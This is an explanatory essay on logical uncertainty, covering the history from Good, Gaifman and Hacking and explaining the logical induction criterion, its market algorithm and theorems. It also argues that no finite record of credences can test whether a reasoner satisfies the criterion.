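# Why theories of logical uncertainty produced few experiments, and whether language models can test them

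## What logical uncertainty is and what a theory of it should provide

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth follows from known axioms or a known computer program, but which nobody has yet worked out. A student halfway through a long calculation faces it, as does a programmer waiting for a slow program to finish. Statisticians and philosophers have written about it since at least 1950, because ordinary probability theory, which works well for dice and weather, does not allow for it. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, introduced the main theory, logical induction, in 2016.

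*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows which program the computer runs but not what the output will be. The input may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see, or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, which the observer has not worked out. A probability of 50% seems reasonable in both cases, but the observer needs to find out how the coin landed to resolve the first uncertainty and can resolve the second by calculation alone.

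A laptop can quickly compute the 87,653rd digit of π. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016) considers the 10^100th digit, which as far as he knows nobody has the resources to compute in a reasonable time. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one in ten. Yuan points out that this is odd, because nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π, and even a proof would not make this particular digit random.

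A reasoner's credence in a claim is the probability the reasoner gives to that claim. For example, someone whose credence is 10% that the digit is a 7 regards 10 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 and nothing otherwise. Mathematicians have credences about many mathematical claims. Before anyone has tested a large number N for divisors, a reasonable credence that it is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

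When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and his co-authors were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two), but they had no rule for how much to raise it. Conjectures also differ from digits of π, which a known program can compute. No known procedure is sure to settle the twin prime conjecture, and the usual axioms might neither prove nor refute it. Doubt about a conjecture is logical uncertainty in the strict sense only if the axioms prove or refute it.

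### Why a coherent reasoner cannot doubt a theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* states the standard axioms of probability for sentences: no probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Credences that obey these axioms are called coherent. For example, credences of 70% in rain tomorrow and 30% in no rain are coherent, but 60% in each would be incoherent because the two should add up to 100%.

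All the trouble comes from one consequence, which is that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B. This holds because B can be true either with A or without it, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and the last term cannot be negative. The rule is sensible for coins, since nobody should think two heads in a row more likely than a head on the first toss.

If the distant digit of π is in fact a 7, arithmetic proves that it is, and so also proves the sentence "if 1 + 1 = 2, then the digit is a 7". By the rule just derived, a reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the denial requires a credence of 0. A credence of one in ten is incoherent in either case. The reasoner must give every theorem probability 1 and every refutable claim probability 0, however long the proofs. Philosophers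 call this requirement logical omniscience.

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) gives an example in which the coherence requirement looks absurd. A first-year logic student has just learned truth tables and has to work out whether Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is a logical truth. It is, so coherence requires the student to be certain of it from the start. But surely it isn't irrational for the student to begin in doubt and grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true.

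The main argument against dropping coherence is about bets and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the reasoner's own credences, that together guarantee it a loss. Coherent credences never permit a Dutch book. But suppose a reasoner has 60% credence in rain and 60% in no rain. It regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both for $1.20, exactly one pays, so it loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

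By the same argument, a reasoner is irrational merely for being unsure about a digit of π. A bookie who has calculated the digit can sell the reasoner a ticket on the 7 for 10 cents if the digit is not a 7, and buy one from it for 10 cents if it is. The loss follows from arithmetic alone, so it counts as guaranteed on de Finetti's formulation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the observation that a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. But a bookie can exploit the 60/60 reasoner by knowing only its prices, whereas exploiting the reasoner who is unsure about π requires knowing more mathematics than it does. The charge of irrationality is therefore convincing against the 60/60 reasoner but much weaker against the other. Most attempts to relax coherence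 try to count a Dutch book against a reasoner only if the bookie needs no extra knowledge. Logical induction does this by admitting only betting strategies that an efficient algorithm can generate.

### Good, Gaifman and Hacking

The British statistician I. J. Good used nearly the same example in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). He wrote that for betting purposes it is natural to give a probability of about 1/10 to the millionth digit of π being a 7, yet under his own theory and most others he had to reject that judgment. He resolved this by changing one axiom. The usual axiom gives equivalent propositions equal probabilities whether or not anyone has noticed the equivalence. Good's alternative applies only "if you have seen that" they are equivalent. Beliefs with a hidden contradiction then count as reasonable until somebody finds it, after which they are "now unreasonable".

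Good thought the matter was practical because chess players and applied mathematicians save time by treating a likely theorem as true. A common example is assuming that a term of a convergent sequence is near the limit because the last three terms are close together. He also recommended betting to sharpen probability judgments, and suggested that the Meteorological Office offer odds with its forecasts.

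Good's axiom does not determine which probability to assign. Someone who has done no calculation and gives 99% to the 7 and 1% to the other nine digits combined has broken no rule. This did not worry Good, whose theory starts from subjective judgments, but it is a serious gap for anyone who wants a theory to explain why 10% is better than 99%. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same complaint about later proposals that relax the inequality until someone has proved the implication.

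Haim Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) gave the first formal account of coherence for sentences with "for all" and "there exists", which arithmetic needs. The account relies on models, which are structures in which all the axioms hold. Gaifman and Snir (1982) also call them "worlds". According to a theorem that Yuan attributes to Gaifman, credences that give the axioms probability 1 are coherent exactly when they match some probability distribution over the models. The credence in a sentence is then the chance that it is true in a model drawn at random from that distribution.

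Coherence allows doubt only about sentences that hold in some models of arithmetic and fail in others. The sentence that expresses the consistency of arithmetic is one, so a coherent reasoner could give it a probability of 75%. But a provable claim holds in every model, and the 10^100th digit of π has the same value in all of them, so a coherent reasoner can't doubt either. Gaifman's coherence therefore describes the state that a reasoner should approach after unlimited thought, but not what the reasoner should believe before then.

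In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that a Dutch book guarantees a loss if the reasoner loses in every personally possible world, meaning every world the reasoner has not yet ruled out by observation or by thought. Pettigrew develops this idea. Someone who has never seen Euclid's proof may not have ruled out a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes. The 60/60 reasoner still loses in every personally possible world, but the reasoner who is unsure about π does not, because it has not ruled out any of the ten digits. On this view, learning a theorem is much like learning an empirical fact, because both rule out worlds.

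Bayes' theorem applies to logical facts once they are treated as something to learn. The philosopher David Corfield gave a worked example in the discussion under Yuan's article. Someone derives a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend then reports that, with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula is certain to pass this check, and Corfield puts the probability that the formula is wrong and passes anyway at 0.1. The new credence is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. A logically omniscient reasoner would learn nothing from the friend's report, because it would already know whether the formula passed.

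However, Hacking's proposal has the same weakness as Good's, because it permits a credence of 10% in the 7 but also many others. Pettigrew accepts a version of Hacking's proposal for people with limited time and memory, and keeps logical omniscience as the standard for an ideal agent without such limits.

### Four demands

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Four of these properties matter most for testing such a theory.

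The method should be computable, meaning that a program can produce the credences and keep refining them, though it will never finish because there is always more mathematics to take into account. This requirement has excluded serious proposals. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues built on Gaifman's work and asked what probability a new sentence should receive, given the probabilities of some others. A year later, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no program can even approximate their distribution.

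The credences should also become coherent in the limit, meaning that as time goes to infinity they settle on values that obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. This requirement does not demand logical omniscience at any finite time, but on its own it does not constrain the credences at any finite time either. For example, a program cannot return both 0 and 1 for the input 7, yet a reasoner could give 100% to both claims until it runs the program, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit.

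Gaifman proposed another attractive property, that a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a universal claim, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, should approach certainty that the claim holds for all of them. No computable method that is coherent in the limit can have this property, and logical induction gives it up.

A third demand fills the gap that Good and Hacking left. When a reasoner knows nothing else that bears on a claim, its credence should match the rate at which similar claims are true. It should give 10% to each possible value of a distant digit of π, provided that there is no quick way to guess the digits. But a claim can be similar to several groups of claims that are true at different rates. About 1 in 230 numbers near 10^100 is prime, but among the odd ones the rate is about 1 in 115. For an odd number of that size,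 the second rate is better because it uses more of what the reasoner can easily find out. An exact version of the demand has to specify which patterns a limited reasoner should have noticed, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the demand as difficult to state formally.

The last requirement is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a reasoner assigns 70% to each of 100 claims and about 70 turn out to be true, it is well calibrated at that level. If 80% of the claims to which it assigns 30% turn out to be true, its probabilities are unreliable.

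Two reasoners can both be perfectly calibrated even if one knows more than the other. For example, there are ten possible claims about the value of a certain distant digit of π, one for each value from 0 to 9. A reasoner that gives each claim 10% is perfectly calibrated, because one claim in ten is true. So is a reasoner that has computed the digit and gives 100% to the right claim and 0% to the others. A measure such as the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, can distinguish them. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. The reasoner that computed the digit scores 0, and the one that gave each claim 10% scores (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.09. Giving every claim 0% scores 0.10, and giving every claim 50% scores 0.25.

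The Brier score also provides a second argument for coherence, of a kind that Pettigrew credits to James Joyce. The reasoner with 60% in rain and 60% in no rain scores (0.4² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.26 whether or not it rains. With 50% in each, it would have scored 0.25 either way. It could therefore have known without a forecast that its incoherent probabilities would be less accurate than 50% and 50%.

### A test that looks easy

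Given these definitions, a theory of logical uncertainty looks unusually easy to test. In an afternoon, a researcher can write down thousands of claims about digits of π or the primality of large numbers, record the credences, run programs to get indisputable answers, and compute the score. The supply of such claims is endless, and checking them doesn't require waiting for events, as checking a weather forecast does.

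Hardly anyone tested a reasoner against these demands. *Logical Induction* consists of definitions, an algorithm, many proofs and a discussion, and it reports no experiment. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", which helps explain why few people tried to run the algorithm. The algorithm's impracticality does not explain why so few people scored another reasoner, such as a simpler program or a human mathematician, against the same demands.

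## How logical induction works

Logical induction treats a reasoner's credences as prices at which the reasoner must trade. If its credence in a sentence is 30%, it must buy or sell shares in that sentence at 30 cents each, in whatever quantity a bettor chooses. Each share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. By the classical Dutch book standard, a reasoner is irrational if even one set of bets guarantees it a loss. Logical induction uses a weaker standard. The reasoner may lose some money to any opponent, and it fails only if an efficient betting program can win an unlimited amount from it while risking a limited amount.

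### Prices, theorems and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues divide time into an infinite sequence of days, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. On day n, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Pₙ(A) is the price of sentence A on day n. They define a market as a sequence of these price lists, one for each day, that a program can compute.

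"Logical Induction" compares a market to a large spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The reasoner fills in one column a day. The spreadsheet separates what the reasoner has already worked out from what it could work out with more effort. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a long row of ones adds up to an even number, and until they have counted, 50% is a sensible entry.

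The reasoner learns theorems from a deductive process, a program that releases a finite number of sentences each day and never withdraws one. Dₙ is the set of sentences released by the end of day n. In the standard example, the program releases on day n every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. A public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs would also work. Either process is slow, and a good reasoner should assign sensible probabilities to many sentences long before the process releases them.

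Logical induction uses worlds to value shares in sentences that are still unsettled. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". In every plausible world, exactly one of A and "not A" is true. But a plausible world may make both "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is an 8" true until the deductive process has released enough sentences to exclude that combination. Plausible worlds therefore resemble Hacking's personally possible worlds, except that a program can check which combinations of true and false remain plausible for any finite list of sentences.

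A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day, which is a rule that sets how many shares to buy or sell in each of finitely many sentences, given the prices up to and including that day's. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the price is 90 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", 5 cents for "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and 98 cents for Goldbach's conjecture. The trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2", sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture, for a net payment of $2.47. A seller owes $1 on each share whose sentence is true. Once the deductive process has released "1 + 1 = 2", these holdings are worth $3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader is at least 53 cents ahead.

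The theory protects the reasoner only against efficient traders. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to write down its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues say that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit on the traders would give a less capable reasoner that needs less computing time.

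Strategies must also be continuous, so a tiny change in prices can change an order only by a tiny amount. Without this rule, a trader could exploit a sentence that refers to its own price, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1; otherwise it is worth nothing. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at every other price would make money whatever price the reasoner chose. A continuous strategy that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between.

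### The criterion

Suppose that a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, that a trader buys one share a day, and that the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has paid $4.50 for nine shares, which are worthless in the worst plausible world. On day 10 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader's ten shares, which cost $5, are worth $10. After that the trader gains another 50 cents every day forever, and it never had more than $4.50 at risk.

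The general definition of exploitation follows this example. For each day n, and for each world that is plausible on day n, calculate the trader's net worth: the cash it has received, minus the cash it has paid, plus the value of its holdings in that world. If Tᵢ is the trade on day i and W(Tᵢ) is its value in world W, the calculation gives the set of numbers

{ W(T₁) + W(T₂) + … + W(Tₙ) : n is any day, W is any world plausible on day n }.

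The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. A market that satisfies the criterion is called a logical inductor.

The definition counts some profits that the trader never collects. Suppose that arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B on its own. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process has released "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10 and the trader's net worth is at least $5. No share ever pays out, because the process never releases either A or B on its own. But if the trader could repeat the trade for ever, it would exploit the market.

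### Two trades

Suppose the reasoner's prices are P(A) = 0.6 and P(not A) = 0.5, which are incoherent in the same way as the credences about rain. A trader sells one share of each for a total of $1.10, pays out $1 on whichever sentence is true and keeps 10 cents. The trader takes no risk, because it makes 10 cents in every plausible world from the moment of the trade. If the reasoner sets the same prices every day and the trader repeats the trade, the trader's profit after n days is $0.10 × n, which grows without bound.

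The rule "sell one share of each whenever the prices add up to more than 1" is not continuous. A permitted version sells a number of shares of each equal to the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. When the prices add up to 1.1, it sells a tenth of a share of each and gains one cent. It still exploits any reasoner whose prices for A and "not A" add up to 1.1 or more on infinitely many days. The prices of a logical inductor may therefore be incoherent on any given day, but the incoherence that an efficient trader can find must shrink toward zero over time.

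As an example of a trade that involves risk, suppose the reasoner always prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 7%, although about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who keeps buying loses 7 cents on about nine shares in ten and gains 93 cents on the rest, for an average gain of 0.1 × 93 − 0.9 × 7 = 3 cents a share. A thousand shares cost $70 and pay about $100.

If the deductive process is slow to reach these digits, a trader that buys a share every day will hold more and more unsettled shares. In the worst plausible world all of them are worthless, so its possible losses have no limit and it does not exploit the market, however favourable the odds. The trader can avoid this by buying one share and waiting until the deductive process has settled that digit before buying another. It then never has more than 7 cents tied up in an unsettled share. If about a tenth of the digits it bets on are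 7s, it loses only a finite amount in its worst early losing streak, and its total gain grows without limit.

Selling A and "not A" makes money from incoherent credences, while buying the 7s makes money from credences that are coherent but don't match the frequency of similar truths. Good's and Hacking's proposals allow credences of the second kind. Logical induction rules them out because some efficient program buys 7s whenever they cost less than 8 cents, and the criterion covers every efficient program, even those nobody has a reason to write.

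### The algorithm

To prove that a reasoner can meet the criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm from three subroutines, which they call Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

Budgeter limits a trader's losses. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and each day it compares what the trader's order could lose in each plausible world with what remains of the budget in that world. If the order could lose too much, Budgeter scales all of it down by the factor

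1 / max(1, today's loss ÷ money left),

using the plausible world where this factor is smallest. For example, suppose that a trader with a budget of $5 has already lost $3 in some plausible world and that today's order would lose another $4 there. Only $2 is left, so the factor is 1/2 and Budgeter halves every purchase and sale. If the trader's own orders would have used up the whole budget in a plausible world on an earlier day, Budgeter cancels its trades from then on. It leaves alone any trader that never loses as much as its budget.

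TradingFirm combines all efficient traders into one, which requires a list of them. No general method can determine which programs run in polynomial time, so TradingFirm goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial, and each day runs the program for only as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and nothing else.

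Trader number k joins the firm on day k. TradingFirm runs it through Budgeter with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, multiplies the trades of the version with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and adds up the results for all traders and budgets. A program can compute this infinite sum because only n traders have joined by day n, and a budget larger than a trader could possibly have lost does not change that trader's trades.

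These shrinking weights limit the firm's total losses to $2, because the version of trader k with budget b loses at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars, and these amounts add up to $2 over all traders and budgets. If trader 10 exploits the market with a budget of $5, that version has a weight of 2^−15, or 1/32,768. Its profit is still unlimited after this weighting, and the rest of the firm can lose at most $2. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, TradingFirm exploits it too. This would be false without Budgeter, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's profits.

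MarketMaker takes a single trader's strategy for the day and searches for prices at which that trader gains almost nothing. It can do this before any trading happens because the strategy specifies the trader's order at every possible list of prices. To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting prices. The rule adds the number of shares the trader would buy of each sentence to that sentence's price, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Suppose a trader orders 0.10 − p shares in "this digit is a 7" when the price is p. At a price of 0.07, it buys 0.03 shares, so the rule moves the price to 0.10. At that price the trader orders nothing, so the rule leaves the price unchanged.

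The proof requires continuous strategies so that this rule is continuous too. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. If the trader buys a share at those prices, its price must already be $1, since otherwise the rule would raise it. By the same reasoning, the trader sells a share only if its price is $0. The trader can't profit in any world by buying at $1 or selling at $0.

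These ideal prices may be irrational numbers, which a program cannot write down exactly, so MarketMaker accepts an approximation. On day n it goes through all finite lists of rational prices. For each list it calculates the trader's gain under every combination of truth values for the sentences in the order, and it stops at the first list for which the gain is never more than 2^−n dollars. Any list close enough to the ideal prices passes, so the search always ends, though it is far too slow for practical use. The trader's gains over all days then total at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1.

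The complete algorithm hands TradingFirm's strategy to MarketMaker each day and publishes the prices MarketMaker finds. These prices keep TradingFirm's total gain below $1 in every world. If any efficient trader could exploit them, TradingFirm would exploit them too, and its gains would have no upper bound. So no efficient trader can exploit the prices, and since a program can carry out every step, a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process.

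The deductive process affects prices only through Budgeter; MarketMaker does not check which sentences are theorems. As theorems arrive, traders that bet on false patterns run out of money and stop trading. Traders that bet on real patterns continue, and MarketMaker has to find prices at which they can gain almost nothing more. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this strongly resembles ensemble methods in machine learning, which combine the predictions of many separate models.

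### Theorems about single sentences and sequences of theorems

The criterion is stated only in terms of money, but dozens of theorems about good reasoning follow from it. They hold for every logical inductor if the axioms are consistent and the deductive process eventually excludes exactly the worlds that contradict the axioms.

Limit coherence is about the price of one fixed sentence as the days pass. The price Pₙ(A) always settles down to a limit, P∞(A). If it swung for ever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limits are coherent in Gaifman's sense, which means that P∞(A) = 1 if the axioms prove A, P∞(A) = 0 if they refute A, and

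P∞(A or B) = P∞(A) + P∞(B)

if they prove that A and B are not both true. A violation of any of these conditions would give a trader a fixed profit every day, as in the sale of A and "not A".

If the axioms neither prove nor refute A, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price instead fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share when it dropped below 50 cents, another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would spend no more than $1 in total but collect an unlimited number of shares, and there would always be a plausible world in which each share was worth $1.

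Most of the other theorems concern a sequence of sentences A₁, A₂, A₃, … and the price of the nth sentence on the nth day, Pₙ(Aₙ). The sequence must be efficiently computable, meaning that a program can write down Aₙ in time polynomial in n. A sentence that is quick to write down can still be very slow to settle. For example, "This program prints 0 on input 40" takes a second to write, but running the program to check might take centuries.

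Provability induction applies to sequences in which every sentence is a theorem. It states that

Pₙ(Aₙ) → 1,

and that Pₙ(Aₙ) → 0 if the axioms refute every sentence in the sequence. Consider a program that in fact always prints 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. For each separate n, they do prove "on input n the program prints 0, 1 or 2", because one can run the program and see. If the deductive process needs 2^n days to do so, it settles the sentence for input 40 after about three billion years. The price of the nth sentence on day n nevertheless approaches 1 as n grows, though the theorem gives no date by which it comes close. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after he had verified enough of the earlier ones.

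The proof shows that if the theorem were false, a trader could exploit the market. Suppose Pₙ(Aₙ) is below 90 cents on infinitely many days. On one such day, a trader buys one share in that day's sentence and holds it until the deductive process settles the sentence, which may take a very long time. The sentence is a theorem, so the share is then worth $1 and the trader has gained at least 10 cents. The trader repeats this on the next day the price is below 90 cents. There are infinitely many such days, so its gains have no limit, and since it holds only one unsettled share at a time, it never risks more than 90 cents. It therefore exploits the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor. The same argument works for any threshold below $1, so the price must converge to $1. The full proof replaces this trader with a continuous one, which buys a growing fraction of a share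 as the price drops through the threshold.

A similar trade enforces coherence between sentences before anyone knows which of them are true. If the axioms prove, for every n, that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true, then

Pₙ(Aₙ) + Pₙ(Bₙ) + Pₙ(Cₙ) → 1.

The prices of "prints 0", "prints 1" and "prints 2" on input n therefore eventually add up to about $1, even when the program is far too slow to run. Each price may still be far from the truth.

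### Theorems about frequencies and bias

Provability induction does not apply to a sequence of sentences about the digits of π, because some of the sentences are true and others are false. Garrabrant and colleagues use digits that are especially hard to compute. Their nth sentence says that digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of powers of fixed height. A logical inductor should assign such a sentence a probability of about 10% until it can determine the answer, but only if no efficient method can pick out some of these digits as more likely than others to be 7s.

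To make the condition exact, they give each sentence a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, and require that the weights add up to infinity. An efficient program must generate the weights, and it may use the market's prices, as long as it does so continuously. A simple weighting gives 1 to every even-numbered sentence and 0 to the others. Write Thm(A) for the number that is 1 if A is a theorem and 0 if it is not. A sequence of sentences that the axioms can settle is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

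Σ wᵢ × Thm(Aᵢ) / Σ wᵢ → p,

where both sums run from i = 1 to n. In words, the same proportion p of the sentences is true in every infinite selection that an efficient method can make. The theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies then states that

Pₙ(Aₙ) → p.

With p = 1/10, the theorem gives a price of about 10% for each of these claims about π, assuming that the digits are pseudorandom in this sense, which nobody has proved. The sequence of claims "1 is prime", "2 is prime", "3 is prime" and so on fails the condition. An efficient program can test each number and give weight only to the primes, so every claim it selects is true, even though the proportion of primes among all whole numbers falls towards 0. On this account, the patterns a limited reasoner should have noticed are those that an efficient program can use to select sentences. A stronger version of the theorem allows p to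 vary from one sentence to the next.

Calibration has its counterpart in a theorem called recurring unbiasedness. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the axioms can settle, and any weighting of the same kind, the average bias up to day n is

Σ wᵢ × (Pᵢ(Aᵢ) − Thm(Aᵢ)) / Σ wᵢ.

A positive value means that the selected sentences were overpriced on average. By the theorem, 0 is a limit point of this quantity, so the average bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. If the weighting selects the sentences with prices near 80%, the result is ordinary calibration, meaning that if the proportion of them that are true converges, it converges to about 80%.

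Being unbiased under every weighting is a much stronger property than calibration. Suppose a reasoner has given 80% to 100 claims, of which only 60 are true. It can become calibrated by also giving 80% to 100 claims it knows to be true, since 160 out of 200 is 80%. But if an efficient program can recognise the added claims, a weighting that selects them will reveal a bias of 20 percentage points.

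The theorem guarantees only a limit point because the truth values of the sentences may be correlated in blocks. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, where every sentence in a block says that the same digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digit should give each sentence a probability of 50%. If the first five blocks are false, true, false, true and false, then 91% of the sentences so far are true after the fourth block, but only 9% after the fifth. The reasoner gave the best available probability every time, but its record looks badly calibrated at the end of nearly every block. It looks well calibrated only when the share of true sentences so far passes through 50%.

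Prompt feedback removes this difficulty. The theorem on unbiasedness from feedback applies when the weighting selects sentences far enough apart that a polynomial-time program can determine whether each one is true before the reasoner has to assign a probability to the next. Formally, only the sentences numbered f(1), f(2), f(3), … may have positive weight, for some strictly increasing function f, and a program must be able to settle sentence f(n) in time proportional to f(n + 1). The average bias then converges to 0. In the block example, a weighting that takes one sentence from each block, with enough time between them, would satisfy the condition, and the other sentences in the block would no longer count as extra evidence against the reasoner.

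### Self-trust

A language that can describe computer programs can also describe the logical inductor itself, so the reasoner has credences about its own later credences. Let m be a day later than n, fixed by an efficient rule such as m = 2n, and let Eₙ stand for the expected value of a quantity according to the prices of day n. One theorem says that

Pₙ(Aₙ) − Eₙ[Pₘ(Aₙ)] → 0.

In the long run, a logical inductor that is 60% confident of Aₙ today will therefore not expect to be 80% confident of it on day m. If the price were predictably going to rise from 60 to 80 cents, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later.

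The self-trust theorem adds that the reasoner regards its later opinions as good evidence. Roughly, for any probability p,

Pₙ(Aₙ, given that Pₘ(Aₙ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means that any shortfall vanishes as n grows. Suppose that a logical inductor now thinks a conjecture unlikely. Asked how likely the conjecture would be if its own credence were going to exceed 95% on day m, it answers with at least about 95%. It expects its later self to change its mind only for good reasons.

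This rough version cannot be quite right, because of sentences that refer to their own prices. Let Aₙ say "my price on day m is below 0.5". If the price on day m is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, and the right credence given that information is 0. The exact theorem avoids the problem by replacing the sharp condition with a gradual one:

Eₙ[1(Aₙ) × Ind(Pₘ(Aₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[Ind(Pₘ(Aₙ) > pₙ)].

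Here 1(Aₙ) is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and pₙ is the chosen threshold for the nth sentence. Ind is 0 when the later price is at or below the threshold, and rises steadily to 1 over a narrow band above it. If the reasoner learns that its price on day m will be exactly 0.5, it gives the self-referring sentence a credence near 0. If it learns only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, it can't tell whether the price will be above or below 0.5, so its credence is about 0.5.

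## Why the theorems predict nothing about a finite record

All the theorems about logical inductors describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. An experiment produces a finite record of some sentences, the credence that a reasoner gave to each of them on a certain day, and whichever answers have come in. Such a record can't show exploitation, which a logical inductor must prevent, because exploitation is defined as unlimited profit. No trader can have made an unlimited profit by day 1,000 or any other day, and a trader that is a million dollars ahead might never make any more.

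### Any finite record fits the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. They call this closure under finite perturbations. Their example is a logical inductor altered to price every sentence at 0 on the 23rd day. Shares in "1 + 1 = 2" are free that day, but the altered market is still a logical inductor because a trader can win only a finite amount in one day.

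The proof starts with a trader that exploits one market and turns it into a trader that exploits the other. Suppose the prices differ only before day N. The original trader may still use those early prices on every later day. For example, every day it might buy a number of shares equal to the price of some sentence on day 1. That price is different in the altered market, so the trader would place different orders every day and might stop making money.

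The new trader is therefore a copy of the original with the first market's prices from before day N written into its code. Wherever the original would look up one of those prices, the copy uses the stored number, which Garrabrant and colleagues call feeding it "false reports". It stores only finitely many numbers, so it still runs in polynomial time. From day N on, it places the same orders at the same prices as the original, so their total profits differ only by a fixed amount from the earlier days. Since the original's profit is unlimited, the copy's is too, and the copy exploits the altered market.

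A finite record of a reasoner's credences cannot show whether the reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion. The logical induction algorithm remains a logical inductor if finitely many of its prices are replaced with any other credences, so even a reasoner that gave 99% to "1 + 1 = 3" for a thousand days could still satisfy the criterion. A reasoner could also fail it, however good its record is. It might price every sentence at 50 cents from the next day on, and a trader that buys "1 + 1 = 2" every day would then exploit it.

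Claims about the long-run frequency of heads have the same defect, since a coin could land tails a million times and still come up heads half the time in the long run. Statisticians can test coins because they also assume that the tosses are independent, which gives every finite record a probability. A fair coin, for example, has about a one in a million chance of landing tails twenty times in a row. The logical induction criterion includes no such assumption. It only sorts infinite sequences of prices into those that satisfy it and those that don't, and it makes no finite record more probable than another.

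The same property is convenient in proofs. For instance, Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one when it conditions on new axioms. Conditioning means dividing by its credence in those axioms, which might be 0 on some days. They show that this credence can be too low on only finitely many days, replace it with 1 on those days, and continue the proof.

### Convergence without a timetable

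According to provability induction, for every margin ε there is a day N after which the price of the nth theorem on day n is always within ε of $1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that nothing limits how large N may be. A logical inductor could therefore misprice the first billion sentences and still satisfy the theorem.

A "day" is not a fixed amount of time or computation. The reasoner has more computing power each day, and the paper describes the pairing of sentence n with day n as rather arbitrary. If a program can quickly write down the nth theorem in a sequence, it can also quickly write down theorem n², so for large enough n, a logical inductor also believes theorem n² by day n. An experimenter who sees slow learning therefore cannot name a day by which the inductor should have assigned a theorem a high probability.

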